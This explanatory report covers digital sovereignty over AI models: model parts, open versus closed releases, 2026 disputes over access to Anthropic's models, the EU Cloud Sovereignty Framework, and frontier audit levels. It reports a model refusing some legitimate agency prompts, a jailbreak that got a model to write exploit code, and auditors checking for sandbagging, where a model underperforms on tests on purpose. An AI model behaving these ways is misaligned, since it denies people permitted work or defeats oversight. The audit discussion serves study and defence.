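# Digital sovereignty over AI models: inspecting them, explaining their decisions and verifying that they follow internal rules

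## What controlling, inspecting and verifying a model mean

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or organisation to control the digital systems it depends on and set its own rules for them. Governments first argued about it in relation to the internet, debating what content may cross a border and where companies may store citizens' data. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI has shifted the argument towards dependence on chips, data and models. A hospital, tax office or bank that adopts a language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) usually gets it from another company, often a foreign one, and may send every request to that company's computers. How much control it keeps depends first on which parts of the model it holds.

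### The parts of a model

When discussing control over a model, it helps to distinguish its training data, training pipeline, weights, serving software and system instructions, because a different body can hold each one.

Models are trained mostly on enormous amounts of text. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss public project, trained their first models on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). Developers then add smaller, more carefully prepared datasets, such as instructions with worked answers, or pairs of answers with the better one marked.

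The training pipeline is the code, settings and steps that turn this data into a working model, from filtering the data and removing duplicates to training and testing the model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, says the pipeline can also include training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save during training. It notes that there is no agreement on how much of this a developer must publish for the pipeline to count as open.

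The pipeline produces the weights, the numbers that determine what the model outputs for a given input. The smaller Apertus model has eight billion of them and the larger has 70 billion. They are stored in files, and anyone who has the files can copy them. A programmer can work out roughly what a program will do by reading its source code, but the link between a model's weights and its behaviour is not as clear.

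Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, a University of Waterloo project, write this whole process down as a graph. Each artifact (a collection of text, a set of examples, a file of weights) is a node, and each computation is an arrow from the artifacts it consumes to the ones it produces. Pre-training, the long first stage, takes a body of text C₁ to weights M₁:

{C₁} → {M₁}

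Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set S₁, takes those weights to new ones:

{M₁, S₁} → {M₂}

Someone who fine-tunes M₁ without access to C₁ or the first arrow controls only the second step. Lin and colleagues call a model "fully open and sovereign" only if every node and arrow upstream of its weights is public and free of proprietary dependencies. They admit that applying this demanding standard takes judgement. Tracing has to stop somewhere, because nobody can follow a web archive back to each person who wrote a page. They also don't decide whether text generated by a proprietary model should disqualify a model trained on it.

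A model's weights produce no text until serving software loads them, accepts a request and runs the computation. For example, *HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Think-32B* (2025), the download page for a model from the Korean internet company Naver, provides the weights under Naver's licence. The user then loads them with a separate program called SGLang, so that other software can send the model questions over a network. Settings in the request can also affect how well a model performs. Apertus 1.5 has an optional thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Turning it on in the request raises the smaller model's scores in mathematical reasoning by up to 20 points without changing the weights.

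System instructions are text that the operator of a service places ahead of the user's message, for instance "You answer questions for customers of this bank. Do not give tax advice." The operator can change them in minutes without retraining the model. Models usually follow these instructions, but the mechanism does not guarantee that they will.

### Who holds each part

The developer trains the model, the provider supplies or hosts it, and the deployer uses it in its own work. One company may fill all three roles, or three companies in different countries may each fill one.

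| Part | Proprietary model behind an API | Downloaded open-weight model | Fully open model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Developer | Developer, which may describe some of it | Public, all or most of it |
| Training pipeline | Developer | Developer, which may describe some of it | Public |
| Weights | Developer, and hosts of its choice | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy |
| Serving software | Provider | Deployer, or a host it picks | Deployer, or a host it picks |
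| System instructions | Deployer, plus any that the provider adds | Deployer | Deployer |

OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are proprietary. Their developers keep the weights private, and customers use the models through an API, an interface that receives inputs and returns outputs. Researchers call this black-box access. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that such customers cannot know the model's architecture or how it was trained. They also have to trust that the API is serving the advertised model and that the next update will not change how it behaves.

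Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi and Meta's Llama 4 are open-weight. A deployer that has the files on its own machines has white-box access, meaning it can inspect the weights and internal computations as well as the outputs. Grey-box access is more limited, such as an API that returns some internal figures along with the outputs. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models themselves, found that users valued working offline, keeping sensitive data on their own machines and avoiding silent updates. They had all these benefits even when the developer had published little besides the weights. A deployer that rents a host to run the same files loses some of these benefits, because the host then controls the serving software.

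Downloaded weights do not include a record of how the model was trained. Donaghy and colleagues argue that if the training data stays secret, users cannot know what biases or preferences training introduced. Lin and colleagues add that an organisation with only the weights cannot rebuild the model with a different mix of data, and may be unable to make further progress if the developer stops publishing new versions.

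Fully open models come with a record of how they were made. The American research institute Ai2 released *Olmo 3* (2025) with every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency that went into it. The Apertus team publishes weights, data, code, training recipes and a charter of the principles that guided the later stages of training. The term "fully open" allows some exceptions. Zingg and colleagues put Nvidia's Nemotron 3 in this class although Nvidia held back data that it had no right to redistribute, and Finland's Poro 34B although some of its datasets are no longer publicly available. Even Apertus was trained partly on answers that other models wrote and that a judge model (a language model used for grading) helped to score. At the scale of leading models, outsiders also have no practical way to confirm that the published data produced the published weights.

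Some releases fall between these classes. Spain's ALIA has open weights and an open pipeline but closed data, while the first version of Singapore's SEA-LION had open weights and data but a closed pipeline. Zingg and colleagues found no notable developer that publishes its data or pipeline but withholds the weights.

### Control and capacity

Official definitions of digital sovereignty vary in whom they cover and how much emphasis they place on law. In the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), EU member states described it as their ability to act autonomously and freely choose their own solutions. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law site, argued that this overlooks the legal meaning of sovereignty, which is the ultimate authority to impose and enforce law. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the declaration does mention setting and enforcing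 a legal framework, though only briefly.

Seven months later, France and Germany put enforcement first and included companies in a joint definition of digital sovereignty. Their paper, published in the German digital ministry's release *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (BMDS, 2026), defines it as the capability and capacity to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies, so that the EU, a state, an administration "or a private organisation" has the final say over its own processes. Under this definition, a bank can have or lack digital sovereignty just as a country can.

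People often confuse digital sovereignty with two narrower terms. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), following Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses "data sovereignty" for whose law covers personal and government data, and "cloud sovereignty" for where hosting happens and who controls access. A bank could have both, with every record on a server in its own country, and still run those records through a model it knows nothing about.

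For language models, Zingg and colleagues distinguish two dimensions of sovereignty. The first is control over who can access, run, inspect and regulate existing models. The second is the capacity to develop critical technologies, or to obtain them without one-sided dependency. This capacity includes chips, data centres, training data and skilled people as well as models.

Publishing a model greatly increases users' control over it, because anyone with the files can examine them, adapt them and keep running them for as long as the hardware lasts, whatever the developer later decides about price, terms or access. It adds much less to a country's capacity, since old models fall behind and a country that cannot train its own has to wait for someone else's next release. Open data and pipelines lower the barrier, but Zingg and colleagues think that getting hold of a model is often the easiest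 part, and that most of the difficulty lies in energy, computing power, data centres and expertise. Tanner and colleagues go further, calling sovereignty over the whole chain, from minerals to applications, "structurally infeasible for almost any country". They recommend mapping the dependencies and spreading them over several suppliers and partners. If they are right, most organisations will keep using models that others built, and control is the dimension they can improve.

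### Open is not the same as sovereign

Lin and colleagues write that "openness concerns accessibility, whereas sovereignty concerns control." The classification by Zingg and colleagues includes examples of each.

HyperCLOVA X THINK is a closed national model. Naver presents it as sovereign AI built for Korea in *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), and reports processing six trillion tokens of Korean and English with a proprietary pipeline. Such a model can reduce the Korean state's dependence on foreign developers, but a Korean bank would still use it through an API, as it would a foreign closed model. Naver also publishes the weights of another model family, SEED, which its product page, *HyperCLOVA X*, lists beside THINK and also promotes as sovereign AI.

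Ai2's Olmo models are fully open but were not built for national sovereignty. Switzerland's Apertus, France's Lucie-7B and Japan's LLM-jp are also fully open, and were built for that purpose. Some national models build on foreign ones. Bulgaria's BgGPT continues the training of Google's Gemma 2, and the third version of SEA-LION builds on Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

South Korea has had to decide how much foreign material a national model may contain. Its science ministry runs a contest for a state-backed domestic model. According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), the ministry requires training from scratch with self-developed architectures, data and learning processes, as well as sovereign control without external licensing constraints. Naver's SEED model passed the benchmarks but was eliminated in January 2026 on originality grounds.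 Naver acknowledged that the model's vision encoder, which turns images into something a language model can process, came from Alibaba's Qwen, as reported in Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project*. By August three teams remained, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, as Lee reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (2026).

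The Naver case separates the two dimensions. Qwen's encoder was openly available, so Naver could presumably have kept running its copy whatever Alibaba did next. But using the encoder cast doubt on whether Naver could build the whole model itself. A government that cared mainly about control might well have accepted the model.

Control does not require publication either. A developer can show a regulator a closed model's data, pipeline and weights under a confidentiality agreement, without making them public. Zingg and colleagues think this may be enough for a country that wants to approve every model before its citizens use it.

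### Inspection, explanation and verification

A bank might use two models. One scores loan applications. It takes figures about the applicant (income, debts, missed payments) and returns a score, and the bank lends if the score is above a threshold. The bank trained this model on its own past loans and holds every part of it. The other is an assistant, a language model that writes to customers. An outside developer trained it, and the bank either uses it through an API or runs downloaded weights.

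The bank has set three rules for the assistant. The assistant must never reveal another customer's data, never promise a loan, and pass every complaint to a person. These are internal rules, which are requirements that an organisation sets for its own systems, based on its own policy or its reading of the law.

Before the bank lets customers use the assistant, it will want to know who trained the model, on what data and starting from whose weights, and what abilities the model has. Inspection means examining a model, its documents, data or internals to learn what it is and what it may do. How much the bank can learn this way depends heavily on the factors in the table above.

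An applicant whom the bank turns down wants to know what in her file counted against her. She needs an explanation, which is an account of why a model gave one particular output. Although the bank owns the scoring model outright and has all its parts, it still needs a method for getting from the model's weights to a reason that a person can use.

Verification means gathering evidence, which can be as strong as a proof, that a stated claim or rule holds, such as that the assistant keeps the three rules. The claim can also be about the model itself, for example that the weights on the bank's server are the ones the developer released.

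These are easy to confuse. Naver's announcement of THINK presents the model's step-by-step reasoning as a reason to trust its conclusions. But a good account of one answer is very little evidence about the next thousand, and the printed reasoning is itself an output that may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The Apertus charter shows what the developers intended, but whether the model behaves that way still has to be tested. Clean training data would not settle that either, since a language model can produce harmful text that was not in its data, as Zingg and colleagues stress. If a bank sends its assistant ten thousand test messages and the assistant never promises a loan, the bank has some evidence that the rule holds, but the test does not explain why.

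Checking each rule requires different evidence. To tell whether a message reveals another customer's data, a checker has to know who will read it, because an account balance that is harmless in a letter to the account holder can be a breach in a letter to another customer. Searching for the word "promise" won't catch every promise of a loan, since most customers would take "you'll have no trouble getting this approved" as a yes. The assistant breaks the rule on complaints if no employee ever hears of one, even if its reply to the customer is courteous and correct. To count such failures, the bank must first decide what counts as a complaint, including when the customer doesn't call it one.

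## Why control over a model matters, and how Europe scores it

### Losing access

The most obvious reason to want control over a model is that someone else may be able to switch it off. In June 2026, this happened to customers of Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, after an order from the US government.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export-control directive suspending access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could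 not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the exploit code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing the finding down. But who was right hardly mattered to its customers, who had no part in the dispute and got no notice.

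The government restored access to Mythos for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, these were the first export controls on specific AI models rather than on chips.

Lifting the restrictions did not fully restore the earlier position. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which said that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic fell short. Some European lawmakers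 called this power a "kill switch".

The service also came back slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller model that checks requests and blocks some. It stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to an older model. Anthropic announced these changes, but a provider can change the model it serves without telling anyone.

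A European bank running its customer assistant on Fable 5 would have been disrupted for two weeks or more, even if it kept its data in Europe. Anthropic withdrew the models from all users, including those who reached them through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The bank could have moved the assistant to one of Anthropic's older models fairly quickly, but it would have had to retest the assistant against its rules (no leaks of customer data, no promises of loans, every complaint passed to a person).

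A contract with a second American developer would have offered only partial protection. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, also at the US government's request. Customers could still use OpenAI's earlier models, but access to the newest generation depended on the US government whichever company they chose.

### A supplier's influence over a model in use

A customer can keep its access and still worry about what the supplier does with the model. The US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, made this argument against Anthropic in 2026. Both sides were American, so the problem is not limited to foreign suppliers.

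US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms were looser than those for ordinary customers, but still ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, directed that the department's AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael explained the reasoning in a memorandum, writing that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running a black box controlled by a hostile party.

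Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, holding that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what a supplier can do to a model after handing it over, based on facts the government did not dispute. Anthropic only provides the model. After deployment on the department's systems, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users ask. The two prohibitions exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. It also cannot patch Claude as a software company patches a program. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the department and its cloud providers test each new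 model before they approve it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

These facts hold for Claude Gov, the version built for national security users. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity as it happens. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners resolved this when they learned of it, and the court saw no sign of malice. Still, a public body doing legitimate work had run into limits that its supplier had set for everybody.

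On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, a 2018 act on procurement security. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The act covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the department needs new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

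The majority also had a more immediate fear. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This fear is hard to reconcile with the undisputed facts in San Francisco, at least for a model already deployed. A model could still refuse a task because of how Anthropic trained it. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) lists Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute among the majority's reasons.

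Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Bot Mutiny recounts her warning that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and being labelled a threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) argued from three earlier cases that the court would probably agree. Unless the full court overturns the panel's decision, the designation under the 2018 act remains in place. The San Francisco ruling against the parallel designation was still in effect when the panel ruled.

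The two courts disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Judge Lin considered the copy already in use, which the supplier cannot alter, while the appeals court considered the copies a customer will need over several years, each with whatever behaviour the supplier has trained into it. Any organisation that downloads a model is in the same position, because with each upgrade it accepts the supplier's latest choices and has to test the model again.

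The case also suggests that more control for the customer is not always good. The prohibition on mass surveillance limited the government, but it protected Americans who were not party to the contract.

### The supply of open weights

An organisation that had downloaded a model's weights could have kept using it during the June suspension, since nobody can recall a file from a customer's own server. It would still depend on the developer for new versions, though, and many of the best-known open-weight families, such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, come from China. A bank that used one of them would also have to check it for political slant, which an open-weight model can pick up in training.

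Customers of a closed American model therefore risk losing access without warning, whereas customers of an open Chinese model risk new releases slowing down or ending, though their existing copies would keep working. For most organisations, the second risk is much easier to plan for.

### How the Cloud Sovereignty Framework turns control into a score

The European Commission has tried to give buyers a way to score such risks. It wrote its Cloud Sovereignty Framework for an October 2025 tender to buy cloud services for EU institutions. In April 2026 it awarded the €180 million contract to four providers (European Commission, *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained*, 2026). The framework covers cloud services as a whole, so AI models are only one part of it.

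A bidder is assessed on eight objectives. The weights in the table come from the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025).

| Objective | Examples of what the Commission looks at | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic | Who has decisive authority over the service, where the financing comes from, whether the service survives if a vendor withdraws support | 15% |
| Legal and jurisdictional | Exposure to foreign laws, and ways for foreign authorities to compel access | 10% |
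| Data and AI | Who controls the encryption keys, where processing happens, who controls the AI models | 10% |
| Operational | Whether EU staff can run and maintain the service without the foreign vendor | 15% |
| Supply chain | Origin of hardware and software, and rights to audit suppliers | 20% |
| Technology | Open standards, open licences, documentation | 15% |
| Security and compliance | Certificates, control of monitoring and logs, independent audits | 10% |
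| Environmental sustainability | Energy use, renewable sources, treatment of old equipment | 5% |

The Commission gave legal and security matters fairly low weights because the tender already had other safeguards for them.

On each objective a bidder receives a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL:

- SEAL-0: parties outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law.
- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies, but authorities can do little to enforce it, and outsiders still have exclusive control.
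- SEAL-2: EU law applies and is enforceable, but material foreign dependencies remain and outsiders have indirect control.
- SEAL-3: EU actors have meaningful but not full influence, and outsiders have only marginal control.
- SEAL-4: the EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies.

A bidder's overall level is the lowest level it reaches on any objective. The minimum in the tender was SEAL-2, and the Commission rejected any bid that fell below it on even one objective.

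The implementation guidance to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* gives more concrete requirements than the short definitions, which are vague. For instance, to reach SEAL-2 on the strategic objective, a service must keep running if the provider loses access to the underlying technology, although it may then go without updates and security patches. A cloud company that only passed its customers' requests on to Fable 5 could not have met this requirement on 12 June, at least for that part of its service, whereas a company that ran downloaded weights on its own machines could have.

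Separately from the level, the Commission calculates a sovereignty score:

Sovereignty score = sum over the eight objectives of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

The same questionnaire produces both the score and the level. The Commission lists possible answers to each question, and each answer carries points and a SEAL. For some questions every answer carries SEAL-4, so they affect the score but cannot lower the level. The evaluator makes the final decision on whether the proposed level fits. The version used for the tender had 43 questions, although the Commission's news article refers to 48 criteria. Nineteen of the questions have to be answered again for every technical layer, such as computing, storage and networks, and the assessment extends to subcontractors and suppliers. This is meant to catch a European company that resells a foreign service under its own name.

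Suppose a bidder gives the best possible answers on everything except Data and AI, where it earns no points and lands at SEAL-0. Its score is

15 + 10 + 0 + 15 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 90%

but its overall level is SEAL-0, so the Commission rejects it. A rival that earns half the points and reaches SEAL-2 on every objective scores only 50% and stays in the competition. The score merely ranks bids that have already passed the minimum. A failure on environmental sustainability, which carries half the weight of Data and AI, would exclude a bidder just as surely.

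Counting the lowest level makes sense because foreign control at one point can undo everything else. European servers and staff are little help if a foreign authority can demand the encryption keys, and an average score would hide that weakness.

### What the framework asks about AI

Two of the four criteria under Data and AI mention AI models. One concerns visibility into who accesses data, when and where, "including auditability of AI model usage". The other is the extent to which models and data pipelines are "developed, trained, hosted, and governed under EU control".

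Neither counts for much in the score, because the whole objective is worth 10% and also covers encryption keys, deletion of data and the location of storage. If we assume, for illustration, that the four criteria carry equal points, EU control over the models would be worth 2.5 points out of 100.

The levels matter more, but the tender's minimum demanded little about where models came from. For SEAL-2 on Data and AI, the guidance requires available logs and full control over data, including encryption, location and deletion. AI designed in the EU appears only at SEAL-3. At SEAL-4, nobody can alter the logs, and European teams carry out the audits. A bidder could apparently meet the minimum with a foreign model, provided that the customer's data stayed under control. The customer would then have data sovereignty without control over the model, which was the problem in the June suspension.

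Buyers can set stricter requirements, because the European Commission lets contracting authorities choose their own minimum level and change the points for each answer. It also encourages private organisations to use the framework. A bank worried about losing its assistant could require SEAL-3 on Data and AI and on the strategic objective, and accept SEAL-2 elsewhere.

The Commission published two main lessons from the tender. First, no provider can reach SEAL-4, the top level, for now, because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. A single foreign processor rules out an otherwise European provider. The Commission suggests relaxing the level, at least temporarily, so that it distinguishes better between providers, especially on their exposure to hostile takeovers.

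The second lesson concerns the evidence. The assessment rested on bidders' own declarations, along with supporting documents and public information, and the Commission found that evaluating these took a great deal of work. It wants to standardise the questions and the evidence that bidders must provide. This would save effort, but buyers would still be relying on declarations. A buyer needs access to a provider's systems to know whether its data is really deleted, so the audit rights in the framework may prove more valuable than the score.

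### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The framework was a tool for one tender, but on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic, the Commission proposed a law that would apply a similar idea across the public sector. According to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), it follows the ordinary legislative procedure. Parliament and the Council of member states must therefore both adopt the act before it can bind anyone, and the June text may change considerably before then.

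It has four "Union assurance levels", numbered separately from the SEALs. The law firm Covington describes them on its blog Inside Global Tech:

- Level 1 requires infrastructure, assets and customer data in the EU. A provider under foreign control must also guarantee that it has no duty to report unexploited vulnerabilities to foreign authorities.
- Level 2 requires all staff who operate the service to be in the EU as well, along with an EU cloud certificate (the scheme for which is unfinished), a complete list of software components, and source code audits of the foreign ones. Providers under foreign control need measures to keep the service running, prevent foreign access to customer data, and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls.
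- Level 3 requires EU ownership and control. The Commission can make an exception for countries that meet certain conditions, one being that they cannot compel cloud providers to degrade or disrupt a service.
- Level 4 removes that exception. It also requires a stronger security certificate and effective control over all software components, with no foreign entity controlling their design, development or maintenance.

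Nearly all cloud providers to the public sector would have to reach level 1. For more sensitive work, in sectors such as energy, healthcare and defence, member states and EU bodies would assess the risks and decide whether to require a higher level. Covington's lawyers expect these assessments to differ between countries, and think public bodies may delay moving to the cloud until they know the outcome. Some private companies in critical sectors could carry out similar assessments, which the Commission could later make compulsory.

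If the act passed as proposed, an American provider seeking level 2 would need measures to avoid exposure to US trade controls. The order against Anthropic was such a control, and in June it led to the worldwide shutdown of a commercial AI service. At level 3, the order surely made it harder for the US government to argue that it cannot compel disruption, though this is not conclusive because the order was directed at a model developer rather than a cloud company.

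### Scoring a supplier is not testing a model

Both schemes cover who owns a service, where it runs, which laws apply to it and who may audit it. Neither includes a test of what a model does. That omission is reasonable for rules about buying cloud services, but it is easy to overlook when a provider advertises a "sovereign" model.

A European company could train the bank's assistant in the EU, run it on European servers and keep logs that nobody can alter. The assistant could earn top marks on Data and AI and still tell customers that their loans are certain to be approved. Reading the logs would help the bank discover this afterwards. A foreign model might follow all three of the bank's rules yet fail to reach the minimum level.

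The framework would also leave out much of what the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over. The description of the Data and AI objective mentions customers' autonomy over AI capabilities, but none of its criteria covers the limits a supplier puts on use. A French or German developer could forbid military uses in its contract, or train its model to refuse them, without losing points.

### The case against seeking sovereignty

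Critics of digital sovereignty can cite the Commission's own remarks about SEAL-4 to argue that if the EU cannot require sovereignty over the whole AI chain in a tender for its own institutions, a single bank or a small state has no chance of achieving it. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues consider such sovereignty infeasible for almost any country.

They are right about the whole chain, but some links can fail faster than others. A chip that an organisation already owns keeps working if the maker's government changes its policy, whereas a hosted model can stop working the same evening. A bank that keeps a tested open-weight model ready on its own servers has dealt with most of the risk of a repeat of what happened in June, without building a model or a chip. Tanner and colleagues advise using several suppliers, and the restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggest that those suppliers should not all answer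 to the same government.

Another objection is that the model an organisation can control may be worse than the best one it can rent. The US government's behaviour supports this. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the same meeting where he threatened Anthropic with the designation. The government had just called the company a security risk, yet the US District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using an early version of Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, around mid-April. A preliminary injunction had suspended the measures before that court by then, so the agencies were not necessarily defying anyone.

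How much an organisation loses by using a weaker model depends on the work. A bank's assistant that explains fees and passes on complaints probably does not need the most capable model, while a security team looking for unknown vulnerabilities may well need it. Even in cybersecurity the difference can be smaller than expected. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 wrote the same exploit code as Fable 5, though only for one fairly simple vulnerability, and Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. An organisation can also use the stronger hosted model every day and keep the weaker one for emergencies. It must then pay for and regularly test a second system, but it loses little quality while the hosted service is available.

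The charge of protectionism is harder to dismiss. The criteria for the strategic objective include EU financing, investment and jobs in the EU, and involvement in EU initiatives, none of which makes a service harder to switch off. The proposed act would also have public buyers consider how much a bid strengthens Europe's technology supply chain. The economic motive is well known. According to Commission figures reported by Inside Global Tech, EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to around 15% by 2022.

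Defenders can reply that a supplier's nationality is a security matter. Fable 5 disappeared because its developer was subject to American law, and no test of the model's quality would have revealed that risk. The proposal also limits how far buyers may favour European firms. The added-value criteria must not decide a contract, and the explanatory text suggests capping them at 15 of 120 points. Level 3 is open to providers from countries that meet the Commission's conditions.

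Both sides have a point, because the schemes mix two kinds of criteria. Questions about foreign compulsion, changes of ownership and continuity without the vendor concern control, while those about jobs and investment concern industrial policy. A government may have good reasons to pursue industrial policy, but it does little for a bank that wants its assistant to stay available. Since the Commission allows buyers to adapt the points, such a bank could give the questions about jobs and investment no weight.

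## Inspecting a proprietary model

With black-box access, a bank can query a model as much as it likes, but the developer decides what else to show and to whom. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) for independent audits of leading developers. Each level gives the auditor more access, and so more grounds for confidence, but an ordinary customer has less access than even AAL-1 provides.

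### Queries only

Zingg and colleagues list three checks that a customer of a closed model can make: studying the answers to its own prompts, rerunning published benchmarks, and comparing the model's behaviour with earlier samples in case the provider has swapped it. The first is the most useful to the bank. Without the developer's help, the bank can send the assistant thousands of invented customer messages, in every language its customers use, and count how often the assistant promises a loan or makes up a fee.

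Queries reveal much less about the causes of a model's behaviour. If the assistant refuses to discuss missed payments, the bank cannot tell whether the model learned to refuse in training, the provider added an instruction, or a separate classifier blocked the message. Some of these causes are much easier to change than others. The bank also cannot rule out behaviour that appears only on inputs it has not tried. Zingg and colleagues point out that a malicious developer of a closed model mainly has to keep the outputs looking normal and pass whatever safety evaluations or audits the law requires.

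### Several versions and settings

At AAL-1, the auditor still works through an API, but can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch the safety classifiers on and off. The auditor also sees the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. These can show, for instance, that an assistant that declined to promise a loan came close to promising one.

The auditor can test the model with the classifiers off to find out what it would do if they failed. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to test "helpful-only" models, which developers train without the usual refusals, because these give a better idea of the worst case. The auditor can compare versions to see whether an update introduced or removed a problem.

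The auditor also receives an organisation chart, some internal information about the system and written statements about how the developer trained it, but largely accepts these statements without checking them. An AAL-1 audit might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion would not cover the developer's other models, or the same model after the developer connects it to a new tool or relaxes a filter.

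### Grey-box access and internal documents

AAL-2 adds partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, some of the training data, records of past incidents, and interviews with staff. The auditor also reads the developer's unredacted safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

This lets the auditor check the developer as well as the model. The auditor can rerun a sample of the developer's tests to see whether the published results were cherry-picked. It can read the records of a release decision, then ask the people involved whether they followed the company's policy. It can also look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, and check that the model under audit is the one customers get.

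An AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving it, so the auditor would probably miss a hidden training run or a careful fraud.

### White-box access

At AAL-3, the auditor has white-box access to every model, sees the training data, and may examine any part of the company over several years. The auditor can look inside a model for signs of behaviour that its outputs do not show, and search the training data for the cause. Records of computing use would show whether the company had trained a large model without disclosing it.

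AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. It would involve tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams and taking sample chips apart. Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
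| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions and settings, a few internal documents | Finds glaring problems, but relies heavily on the company's word | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, logs, safety cases, interviews | Finds negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, any internal process | Finds most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
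| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus physical inspections and verified hardware | Should detect deliberate deception, even in small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

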